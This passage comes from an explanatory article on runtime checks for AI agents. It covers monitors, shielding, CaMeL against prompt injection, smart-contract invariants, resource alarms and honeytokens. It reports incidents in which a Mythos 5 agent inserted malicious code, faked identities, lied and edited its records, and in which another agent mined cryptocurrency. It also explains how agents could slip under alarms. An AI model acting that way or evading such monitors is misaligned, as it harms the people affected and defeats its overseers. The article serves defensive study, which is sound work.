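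A monitor cannot enforce a rule that no information leaks, for another reason. Suppose the agent emails a supplier the single word "yes". The email reveals something about the budget if the agent would have written "no" under a smaller one, but nothing if it would have written "yes" whatever the budget. The rule, called noninterference, requires an outsider to see the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the secret, and the monitor observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading the budget", but this blocks harmless emails too.

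Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives a machine-checked proof that this gap affects agents. In one example, the agent sends an outsider either a 1 or a 0. Neither number is secret, so each message passes a check on where its contents came from, but planted text can make the agent choose between them based on the user's private notes. An outsider who sees the monitor refuse a request also learns a private setting if the refusal depended on it.

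Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker extended Schneider's theory in 2005 with edit automata, monitors that can suppress actions and insert new ones as well as halt the program. Suppose a rule requires every withdrawal from one account to be followed by a deposit in another. If a monitor can only halt the program, it can't guarantee that the deposit will follow once it lets the withdrawal through. An edit automaton holds the withdrawal back until the program makes the deposit, then releases both. If the deposit never comes, neither account changes. Atomix's queue and Cordon's outbox work in much the same way.

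Edit automata can enforce some rules that aren't safety properties, but only when the program can continue without the result of the suppressed action. They still monitor one run at a time, so they don't solve the problem of leaks.

### Designs that keep a safe way out

A check that tests only the next step can catch a problem too late. Suppose the purchasing agent has €5,000 left to spend and signs a twelve-month contract at €1,000 a month. The first payment is within the limit, but by the sixth the company has to break either the contract or the limit. Two designs developed outside the field of language models look further ahead to avoid this.

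Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, verified controller stands by. Engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine within its safety limits. Decision software leaves the complex controller in control only while every state the machine could reach before the next check lies inside that region. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose new flight controls had a backup based on the simpler, long-proven control laws of the 747.

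Simplex requires equations for how the machine moves, limits on disturbances such as wind, and accurate sensors, but no understanding of the complex controller. For the purchasing agent, the simple controller could be an ordinary program that reorders the usual quantities from the usual suppliers. Some tasks have no such fallback. For example, halting an agent halfway through moving a database to a new server may be as harmful as letting it continue.

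Shielding comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, block any action after which safety can no longer be assured. The method first computes the states from which the system can stay safe indefinitely:

1. Start with *W*₀, the set of all states that break no rule.
2. Form *W*ₖ₊₁ by keeping only the states in *W*ₖ that have at least one action after which every possible next state is also in *W*ₖ.
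3. Repeat until the set stops shrinking. Call the result *W*.

During operation, the shield permits an action only if every state that could follow is in *W*. By construction, each state in *W* has at least one permitted action, so the agent always has a move.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a water tank. In a simplified version, a 100-litre tank gains up to 2 litres a minute while a valve is open, and the valve must stay open for three minutes once opened. If the valve opens at 95 litres, the tank will hold at most 97 litres after one minute, but it could hold 101 litres before the valve can close. The shield therefore permits opening only at 94 litres or less. A shield programmed with the terms of the twelve-month contract would block it for the same reason.

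The shield needs a finite model of everything that could happen in its surroundings that matters to the rule, but not the probability of each event. The guarantee fails if the model leaves out something that can happen, such as the tank gaining 3 litres a minute. While the model holds, both designs work whether the controller is mistaken, manipulated or adversarial, provided it can't tamper with the check. Such guarantees are realistic for account balances, stock levels and access rights, but much less so for an agent's emails, because nobody has a complete model of how suppliers, customers and colleagues will respond to an agent.

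### Checks built for language-model agents

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that software applies while an agent runs. Each rule has a trigger, one or more tests, and a response. For example, a rule triggered by any bank transfer can test whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, ask the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Running the tests takes about 1 to 3 milliseconds.

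Tests of a robot agent covered ten categories of hazardous tasks, such as fire and electric shock. The agent carried out between 0% and 79% of these tasks without the rules, depending on the category, and none with them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell slightly with the rules, from 58.6% to 54.3%. However, Wang and colleagues wrote the rules by hand from the risk descriptions supplied with the test, so the result shows that the language can express suitable rules but not that people would have thought of them beforehand.

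Some of these rules generalise much better than others. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants, prevented 96 hazardous scenarios. For a coding agent, by contrast, Wang and colleagues wrote a separate rule for each of 25 kinds of risky code. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the coding rules from a tenth of the scenarios, those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. For the robot, o1 wrote a rule that banned pouring altogether, which would also have stopped the robot from watering plants.

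CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is aimed at prompt injection. It uses two models and an interpreter, the software that runs a program step by step:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order.
2. A second model, which can't use tools, reads invoices, emails and web pages and extracts the values that the program needs.
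3. The interpreter runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from, and checks each tool call against the company's rules.

Suppose a manager asks the purchasing agent to pay this month's paper invoice. The program extracts the amount from the invoice, looks up the account number in the supplier database and makes one payment. Text planted in the invoice can't add a second payment. If a rule requires account numbers to come from the database, the interpreter also refuses a number that came from the invoice. The planted text can still change the amount, so the company also needs the invariant on approved orders.

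In the most recent tests, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*) studied groups of agents in which one delegates work to others. Protecting each agent with CaMeL left a gap. When one agent passed its results to the next as part of an instruction, the second agent treated outside text in those results as a trusted request. The researchers closed the gap with multi-CaMeL, in which agents send instructions and data separately and the data keeps its record of where it came from.

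They tested five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, with 949 attacks per model in each configuration. They also used a separate set of 112 industrial tasks to measure the effect on useful work. The table includes AgentSpec for comparison.

| Check | Harmful outcomes, without → with the check | Change in success on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, robot tasks | 0–79%, depending on category → 0% | −4.4 percentage points |
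| CaMeL on each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% of attacks | −21.6 points on average; −13.4 for the two strongest models |
| Multi-CaMeL | 12.9% → 0.0% of attacks | −24.8 points on average; about −14 for the two strongest models |

The averages overstate what CaMeL adds to the strongest models. Without protection, 1.5% of the attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5, while 36% succeeded against the older GPT-4.1. On this test, a company using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would lose some useful work for no measured gain in security. However, the test uses fixed attacks, and attackers who adapt have succeeded against every leading model in larger trials. CaMeL's restriction on the order of tool calls holds however persuasive the planted text is, which matters most where a single successful attack would do serious harm.

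Much of the lost work results from the model planning before it sees any tool output. It must write code to process that output, so it needs an exact description of the format, and it can't change the plan when a document contains something unexpected. Stronger models handle these constraints better.

CaMeL's tracking is also incomplete. It runs programs written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that language features such as error handling make it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. Dongol's example of the 1 and the 0 applies to CaMeL's normal mode, which tracks the data in a message but not the choices that led to it. A stricter mode is designed to track those choices too.

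Dongol also analyses a simpler defence. As soon as the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could misuse. To judge such defences, Dongol compares the agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys planted instructions. A leak counts against the defence only if the imaginary agent could not also have caused it. By this standard, withdrawing the tools is secure for every plan.

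The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, that secrets don't affect when the model follows a planted instruction, and that the outsider sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing. The safeguard also considerably limits what an agent can do. For example, a purchasing agent that has read a supplier's email can no longer reply to it.

Human approval can restore some of this ability, but its protection depends on how specific the approval is. If a manager approves "one email", an injected instruction can make the agent use that approval on a different message before it sends the intended one. If the manager approves the exact text and recipient, the check blocks any message that differs in either.

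### Smart contracts as a field test

Real attacks on smart contracts provide evidence about runtime checks. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain such as Ethereum that holds and moves digital money according to fixed rules. Every use of it is a public transaction, and if a condition in the program fails, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction. Contracts therefore have complete mediation, meaning every action goes through the program's rules, and can undo a failed transaction exactly. Companies' systems often lack both features. Thieves also have a strong incentive to look for gaps in the contracts.

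In *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked whether generic invariants would have stopped past thefts. They collected 27 exploits from February 2020 to August 2022 that each cost more than $300,000, along with the 42 exploited contracts. They took 23 invariant templates, such as "no single payout exceeds ___", from research papers, audits and existing contracts. Their software used 70% of each contract's pre-attack transactions to fill in the blanks. They then tested the resulting invariants on the remaining 30% and on the attack itself.

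One of the attacks took about $33.8 million from Harvest Finance, an investment service, in October 2020. During the attack, the supply of one of the service's tokens jumped from 128 million to 179 million. A cap of 160 million would have made the attack unprofitable without affecting any earlier customer. Setting that cap would not have required knowing how the attack worked.

Chen and colleagues also checked, for each blocked exploit, whether an attacker who knew about the condition could have changed the attack and kept a similar profit. The table shows four of the single conditions and the two best combinations.

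| Condition | Exploits blocked, out of 27 | Legitimate transactions refused | Exploits fully blocked if the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only users' own accounts may call the contract, not other programs | 15 | 0.2% | 15 |
| Cap on each payout | 17 | 0.4% | 12 |
| Cap on values used to calculate payouts | 18 | 1.6% | 12 |
| Cap on the computing allowance at the start of a call | 18 | 2.4% | 0 |
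| Best combination for blocking exploits | 23 | 3.99% | 20 |
| Best combination with few false alarms | 20 | 0.28% | 18 |

A count of blocked exploits isn't enough to judge a condition. The cap on the computing allowance tied for the most exploits blocked by a single condition, but attackers could easily have adjusted the allowance without changing the theft. The allowance happened to be unusual in past attacks, whereas a large payout is often what makes an attack profitable. Customers can usually stay under a payout cap by splitting a withdrawal into several parts, but many attacks work only in a single transaction.

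More conditions aren't necessarily better. An earlier tool, InvCon+, produced an average of 2,054 conditions per contract. Together they blocked only 3 of the exploits and refused 74% of legitimate transactions. The combination with few false alarms needed about 12 conditions per contract.

These figures probably overstate how well the conditions would stop new attacks. Chen and colleagues chose the best combinations using the same 27 exploits they report results on, and the Harvest attack inspired the templates that limit computing. Conditions can also stop working when the surrounding system changes. Both combinations rely on the rule that only users' accounts may call the contract. Chen and colleagues warned that a coming Ethereum upgrade could make this rule easy to bypass, and since the Pectra upgrade of May 2025, users' accounts have been able to run code.

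However, two of the apparent false alarms were real thefts that nobody had reported. The checks flagged them without any description of the attack, which is what a safeguard that doesn't depend on predicting failures should do.

A later study, *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (Bobadilla, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), tested conditions that experts wrote for particular contracts. Two researchers each spent up to eight hours per case studying a known exploit and writing a condition to stop it. Even with full knowledge of the attack, they succeeded in only 28 of 53 cases (53%), although people who knew the contracts better might have succeeded more often. The final collection includes only the 28 successful conditions, which is why every condition in it stops its attack.

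To see how the new conditions would have affected past use, Bobadilla and colleagues replayed 108,637 earlier transactions. The conditions changed the outcome of 1.4% of them. The rate is this low because two busy contracts, whose conditions changed almost nothing, account for 93% of the replayed transactions. At the investment service Yearn, by contrast, the condition blocked 88 of 93 earlier calls, because it allowed only the service's governing account and the researchers had overlooked a legitimate maintenance program. Of the 1,526 changed transactions, 969 (63%) came from contracts where the researchers judged their own condition too strict. Many of the rest were earlier thefts, rescues or unintended uses.

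Bobadilla and colleagues found that three automatic tools reproduced only 2 of the 28 expert conditions. This is consistent with the better results Chen and colleagues reported in 2024, because Chen and colleagues counted any condition that blocked the attack, while Bobadilla and colleagues counted only those that matched the experts' own.

### Is writing an invariant a form of prediction?

Invariants and blocklists both take some foresight, because someone has to choose them before the failure happens, but they require different knowledge. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system with 170 rules and 42 patterns for recognising dangerous commands, including disguised ones. It reached the right verdict in 96.7% of 630 test scenarios, but Yang had already patched the rules, so this wasn't a test on unseen attacks. Such a system has to recognise each new way of deleting a customer record,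 whereas the invariant on archived copies only requires someone to know that customer records matter.

Limits on general quantities such as payouts stopped many smart-contract attacks, even though they were set without knowledge of the attack method, and software could derive these limits from normal use. Conditions specific to one business's logic were much harder to find, even in hindsight. These results suggest that a company can start with generic conditions on money, deletions and access, but will probably miss some of the specific ones. It can check the conditions against past work to find any that are too strict before they block anyone.

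Conditions also need maintenance. In the 2024 study, caps on a token's total supply blocked 7.9% of legitimate transactions on average, mostly because the supply kept growing after the software had set the cap. A company needs to know that its checks still run, and OpenAI plans to test its security invariants continuously.

### Harm within the rules

An agent can do damage without breaking any invariant. It could buy overpriced paper from an approved supplier, or order far more than the company needs, and every payment would still match an approved order. Sterling acknowledges that if an invariant expresses a policy badly, the software will enforce the bad version. The invariant that no customer record disappears has this flaw, because an agent could replace every address and phone number with a blank without breaking it.

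In 2022, an attacker used the voting rules of Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issues a digital currency meant to track the dollar, to cause losses of about $182 million. The attacker borrowed enough tokens to win a vote, used them to approve a proposal that transferred the project's money, and repaid the loan in the same transaction. The contract carried out the proposal because it had received enough votes, and the rules did not require voters to have held their tokens for any length of time.

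A mistaken agent may cause this kind of harm by chance, an outsider can cause it by planting false prices or delivery terms, and an adversarial agent can search for ways to cause it. One defence is to keep the facts an invariant depends on out of the agent's control. If the purchasing agent can mark its own orders as approved, the limit on payments will always hold but won't protect anything. A person or a separate system should approve the orders, and the archive should keep earlier versions that the agent can't overwrite.

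More specific conditions can cover some of the remaining cases. The software could require a second quote for purchases above a certain amount, or compare each order with past orders. Each added condition causes more false alarms and requires designers to foresee more of the ways the agent could fail, and none can determine whether a permitted purchase was a good idea.

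## Alarms on resource acquisition

An agent can satisfy every invariant and still behave in a way that should worry its owner. For example, the purchasing agent, whose task is to compare paper prices, might one night open credit accounts with six suppliers, request an administrator's password and start forty copies of itself. The task requires none of these steps, so the owner has reason to investigate even if the company's rules allow each one and nobody knows what the agent is trying to do.

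An agent can use money, computing power, credentials, privileges and copies of itself to pursue many different goals. An alarm that goes off when the agent gathers more of these than its task needs can therefore warn of trouble even when nobody knows what the agent is trying to do. Unlike a budget, the alarm doesn't have to stop the agent, so a company can set its threshold far below the level at which it would block the agent's work.

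The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such tripwires in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to the book, describes them as tests that people run on an AI system without its knowledge, shutting it down if it crosses some boundary. They can add honey pots, which tempt a badly behaved system into revealing itself. The guide objects that a tripwire only stalls a dangerous system without making it safe to use. This limitation matters less to a company that can replace its purchasing agent.

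### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Bostrom also argued that some intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, help with almost any final goal. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of it into mathematics. They model the world as a finite set of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state, and every state carries a reward. The agent always chooses the actions that bring the highest total reward, with later rewards counting less according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is then

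POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from *s* onwards. The average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state has to stay there, so its power is that state's average reward, 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With nine states to choose from, the average is 9/10.

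According to the main theorems, an action that leads to more options than another is optimal for at least half of the ways to assign the rewards. For example, suppose an agent could end up in shutdown or in one of three other states that it can reach only if it keeps running. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18.

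The proof covers agents that choose optimally in a finite world whose state they can fully observe, and it requires the options to match in a precise way. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. But they only conjecture that such agents will accumulate resources at others' expense, and they give an example of an environment where gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, 2022) extends the results to many ways of choosing that aren't optimal. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training rewards is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

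The main criticism concerns the word "most". In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's rewards does little to predict how the agent will behave, because training doesn't pick one of them at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady who wants to cross the street and few ways to help her, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Turner and colleagues themselves acknowledge in their paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

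Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The same theorems imply that most reward functions would then favour entering Dreamland. If agents would in fact go there, adding a Dreamland would be an easy fix for the danger. If they would avoid it because they recognise that it amounts to shutdown, then the number of options is not a good guide to their behaviour.

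Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the instrumental convergence thesis but argues that it may not predict much, because it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. The thesis is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

These objections are strong reasons not to use the theorems to forecast a catastrophe, but an alarm depends on a much weaker assumption. It is useful if runs that go wrong gather unneeded resources more often than runs that go well, whether the failure comes from a hidden goal, an outsider's instruction or a loop that keeps starting new copies. A company has to measure the size of that difference, because no theorem can establish it.

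### Designing the alarm

The company first has to choose what to meter and where. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the record, so good sources are the cloud provider's bill, the log of the system that issues credentials, and the firewall. Next, the company estimates normal use, preferably for each kind of task, because a run that compares prices needs far fewer resources than one that reorganises the stock database.

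The company then sets the threshold according to how many false alarms it can accept. If it picks a level that 999 out of 1,000 normal runs stay below, about 0.1% of normal runs will set off the alarm, provided that future work resembles past work. Estimating that level takes many thousands of runs, because only one in a thousand exceeds it.

Finally, a person or an automated system has to respond to the alarm. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that either halt the agent or pass the case to a person. It recommends stronger monitoring where the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse, or the agent can freely choose and combine tools. Such monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and a badly tuned monitor can overwhelm the people who read its alerts.

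Three kinds of alarm suit different kinds of gathering:

| Alarm | What sets it off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A total far above normal, such as processor hours, money or running copies | Slow growth and busy periods |
| Privilege | A new kind of access, such as an account, credential or permission the agent hasn't used before | Tasks that need new access |
| Honeytoken | Any use of a fake credential, file or tool | Agents that never come across the fake or that recognise it |

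A volume alarm works well for catching a mistaken agent stuck in a loop, but it would have been useless at PocketOS, where the agent used one token and deleted the database with one command. A privilege alarm could have detected that the token came from outside the agent's task, but it would have helped only if it had held the command until someone responded.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company runs agents 100,000 times a day and 10 of the runs are bad. An alarm catches 90% of the bad runs and goes off by mistake in 0.1% of the good ones.

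| | Runs per day | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9 |
| Good | 99,990 | about 100 |

Only 9 of about 109 alarms are real, or 8%. In general, if a share *p* of runs is bad, the alarm detects a share *d* of those, and it goes off in a share *f* of good runs, then

share of alarms that are real = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Even if the alarm caught every bad run, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 9%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.009%. Adding meters would increase the number of false alarms. With twenty independent meters, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, nearly 2% of good runs would set off at least one, which is about 2,000 false alarms a day.

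People tend to overlook how rare the bad cases are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson warned of it in 2000 for systems that detect computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) gives the example of an organisation that receives 2.5 terabytes of data a day and judges every packet, the small unit in which networks send data. If 0.37% of the packets cause false alarms, the organisation gets about 443,000 of them an hour. At 12 alerts per analyst per hour, it would need nearly 37,000 analysts on every shift. At the same pace, one analyst could review the 109 alarms in the agent example in about nine hours. It therefore helps to judge whole runs instead of single packets or tool calls.

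*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes the same problem in practice. Its detector for malicious commands produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still recommend having analysts sort through the extra alarms rather than tightening such a detector so much that it misses real attacks. That is reasonable when there are a hundred alarms a day, but not when there are 443,000 an hour.

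An alarm that is usually wrong can still justify an automatic pause. In the example, pausing after every alarm would interrupt 100 good runs to catch 9 bad ones. This is worth doing if stopping a bad run prevents more than about 11 times the harm that a needless interruption causes, which is often the case when an interrupted run can resume after ten minutes.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on where the company uses the detector. If 10 out of 122 runs were bad, as in the British tests described below, about 99% of alarms from the same detector would be real.

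### Honeytokens

A honeytoken, such as a fake password, avoids much of this problem because normal work should never touch it. Suppose only half of the bad runs use the fake password, but only one good run in 100,000 does. The company then gets five real alarms a day and one false one, so 83% of the alarms are real, even though this alarm misses far more bad runs than the previous one.

Security staff used honeytokens long before there were AI agents. *PHANTOM* (2026) reports that Lance Spitzner distinguished four types: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest later proposed honeywords, decoy passwords stored among the real ones. Someone who steals and cracks the password file can't tell which passwords are real, and trying to log in with a decoy alerts the server.

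Decoys for AI agents can also be tools. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that watches for calls to fake tools with names such as "admin_shell". According to the paper, any such call confirms a prompt injection with 100% precision, because no harmless request leads to these tools.

Honest agents, unlike most honest employees, may try any credential that looks useful, so they may also set off an alarm tied to a fake password. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a small test service with protected records and ran several agents against it. One was a legitimate client that already had the correct key in its prompt. It still fetched a debugging page, found a planted key there, used it instead of its own and lost its access. This was a single case with a small model. If 0.1% of good runs did the same, only about 5% of alarms from the fake password would be real.

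*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) proposes reducing such accidents by keeping the real credentials in the software that runs the tools and showing the model only fakes. An honest agent then has no reason to write out a credential, so a fake that appears in its answer is a strong sign of a leak. The design doesn't cover credentials that a model passes in a tool call.

### Where to put the bait

Ghifiardi's other tests show how much the position of a honeytoken matters. In the first, a model with 9.7 billion parameters was given access to a service that accidentally displayed a real key. Two sessions also included decoys, among them a backup file with a fake key. In both, the agent ignored the decoys, read the real key and exported the protected records within six requests. Once it had the real key, it did not need to explore further.

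Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a model of 4 billion parameters, in three set-ups:

| Set-up | Records exported | Agent detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Page displays the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Page displays a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented the theft just as well as replacing it with a fake key (a honeytoken), so the honeytoken added no measurable prevention. But without it, the company would not have known that an agent was looking for a way in, and the agent could have kept looking.

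In a further test, when an attacking client logged in to a decoy server, the system withdrew the client's access and refused its next request within about 0.3 seconds. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The block in these experiments lasts 15 minutes, which limits the damage from a false alarm.

Both models were small, and a stronger agent might be more suspicious of the bait. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them. An agent can recognise a decoy most easily when it doesn't fit its surroundings, when the agent can read the file that lists the decoys, or when the decoy uses a published default. For example, the decoy tool names in *Beyond Pattern Matching* are public, so a model may have seen them in training. A company should choose its own names.

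Honeytokens can work even if the agent knows they exist, as long as it can't tell which credentials are fake. If a share *q* of the credentials within its reach are fakes and it tries *m* of them at random, its probability of avoiding every fake is about (1 − *q*)^*m*. If half are fake, an agent that tries three has about a 12.5% chance of escaping notice. An agent that can recognise the fakes always escapes notice, however many there are. If it only suspects that some are fake, it may leave real credentials alone too, which also protects the company.

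### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

A more general alarm ended an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two simulated networks in which agents had to solve a security challenge. The institute did 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. The agents worked in virtual machines, and none tried to break out of them.

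In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which apparently mistook a public open-source project for part of its challenge and tried to insert malicious code into it. The agent invented identities to press the project's maintainers to accept the code, and sent people harmful files. When somebody publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

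A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, a suspicious stranger tested the code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to that sandbox.

The agents had been acting since 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected data leaving one of the test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began to review the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

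The loss grows with the time to notice plus the time to stop, according to the earlier formula for reactive safeguards. In this case, noticing took more than two days and stopping took at most an hour. Stopping the agents twice as fast would have shortened the episode by about 1%, so nearly all of the possible improvement was in noticing sooner.

The alarm came from general monitoring of the institute's network, and the evaluation itself had no monitor. The institute was partly lucky that the agent used a conspicuous kind of traffic. A privilege alarm might have gone off much earlier, because creating accounts for invented people was not part of the challenge. The agent needed an account on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, before it could submit any code, and it later created another to support its own proposal.

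The incident is also some evidence that hard tasks push agents towards forbidden methods. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the permitted scope. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed, so fixing the tasks would not have been enough to prevent this.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes two outside experts on the case. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, sees the same failure in this case and those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: "they weren't being monitored." Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, considers the experiment reasonable but agrees that a purpose-built monitor should have been running from the start. AISI now plans monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, tighter network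 controls, and checks that each task is solvable. Someone also has to act on the warnings in time, and before the Hugging Face attack the response came too late.

### Cryptocurrency mining during training

In another case, an agent diverted computing power to a purpose nobody had given it. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how an Alibaba-linked team used reinforcement learning to train ROME, an agent model for programming and other tasks. Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. The traffic included attempts to reach the internal network and activity that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing long calculations.

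The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations kept returning at irregular intervals in different training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently occurred when the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started these actions itself. It had used the team's graphics processors for mining and had opened a remote-access connection to an outside address. Neither action was requested in any prompt or needed for the agent's tasks.

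The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of training but doesn't identify a goal that the mining served. It also doesn't report how many episodes there were or how much computing power the agent diverted. The case shows that an agent can gather resources without being told to, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent did so for the reasons in Bostrom's argument or Turner and colleagues' theorems.

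The alarm did not depend on why the agent was mining. The firewall reported the traffic before anyone suspected the agent, and the training results had given no warning. To find the cause, though, the team had to match the times of the alerts to a separate record of the agent's actions. Detection also relied partly on knowing what mining traffic looks like. If the agent had used the processors for something less familiar, it might have been noticed only because it tried to reach the internal network or because somebody metered the processors.

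### Slow gathering, many agents and legitimate needs

An adversarial agent that knows about a volume alarm can stay just below the threshold. The danger is greatest when the company keeps updating its estimate of normal use. Suppose the alarm goes off at twice the previous week's level. An agent that increases its use by 50% every week never triggers the alarm, but after ten weeks it uses about 58 times as much as at the start.

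A better method adds up small excesses over a fixed baseline. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control in factories. Let *x*ₜ be the use on day *t*, *μ* the normal level and *k* a small allowance for ordinary variation. The software keeps a running score

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

and raises the alarm when the score exceeds a limit *h*. Suppose normal use is 100 processor hours a day, the allowance is 10 and the limit is 200. An agent that uses 130 hours a day would never trigger a simple alarm set at 200 hours a day. But it adds 20 to the score every day and sets off this alarm on the eleventh day. If the alarm stays silent for *T* days, the agent's total excess over normal use is at most

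*kT* + *h*.

In the example, that is 500 hours in a 30-day month. The method therefore limits slow gathering but doesn't prevent it, so a long-lived agent also needs a cap on the total it acquires.

Agents can also spread resource acquisition among themselves. If fifty agents each use 5 hours a day more than normal, and each agent's daily use has a standard deviation of about 10 hours, one agent's excess is only half a standard deviation, too small to notice. The fleet's total excess is 250 hours. If the agents' use varies independently, the total has a standard deviation of only 10 × √50, or about 71 hours, so the excess is about 3.5 standard deviations, which a meter for the whole fleet could detect. Measuring the whole fleet helps less if all the agents are busy at the same times, as purchasing agents are at the end of a month.

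A fleet-wide total still misses resources that agents leave for one another. In the AISI incident, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. A meter that started from zero with each run would have shown only modest totals. The company should therefore keep counting an account or credential until somebody closes it, even after the run that created it ends. In Ghifiardi's tests, cutting off the agent that triggered a honeytoken left the agents working with it connected. This keeps innocent agents from being cut off by a false alarm, but when agents may be cooperating, one triggered honeytoken is a reason to examine the others too.

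Legitimate tasks that need more resources are harder to handle. Moving a database to a new provider requires new servers, new credentials and a second copy of the data, which an agent stealing the database would also need. One solution is to have a person or a separate system approve the expected resources before the task begins. The alarm then measures the difference between approved and actual use. The agent can propose the estimate but, as with its purchase orders, shouldn't be able to approve it.

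As with emails, a specific approval protects more than a vague one. If the agent is approved for "two servers and one database credential until Friday", a third server can still trigger the alarm. Approving "whatever the move requires" effectively switches the alarm off. Even a specific approval won't cover every need, though. If the move fails halfway and the agent asks for another server to repair it, the request will look suspicious, and a person may have to decide within minutes whether stopping the agent would do more harm than letting it continue.

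## Stopping an agent once a limit is reached

When an agent reaches a limit or sets off an alarm, the software around it can respond in five ways:

| Response | Example with the purchasing agent | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | The software blocks a €6,000 order and the agent carries on | An agent that can try another route |
| Pause | The agent takes no further steps until someone resumes it | Orders already sent, and work half done |
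| Revoke credentials | The payment system and the database stop accepting the agent's keys | Code that still runs, and any keys nobody knew about |
| End the run | The software shuts down the agent's virtual machine | Half-done work, and anything the agent started elsewhere |
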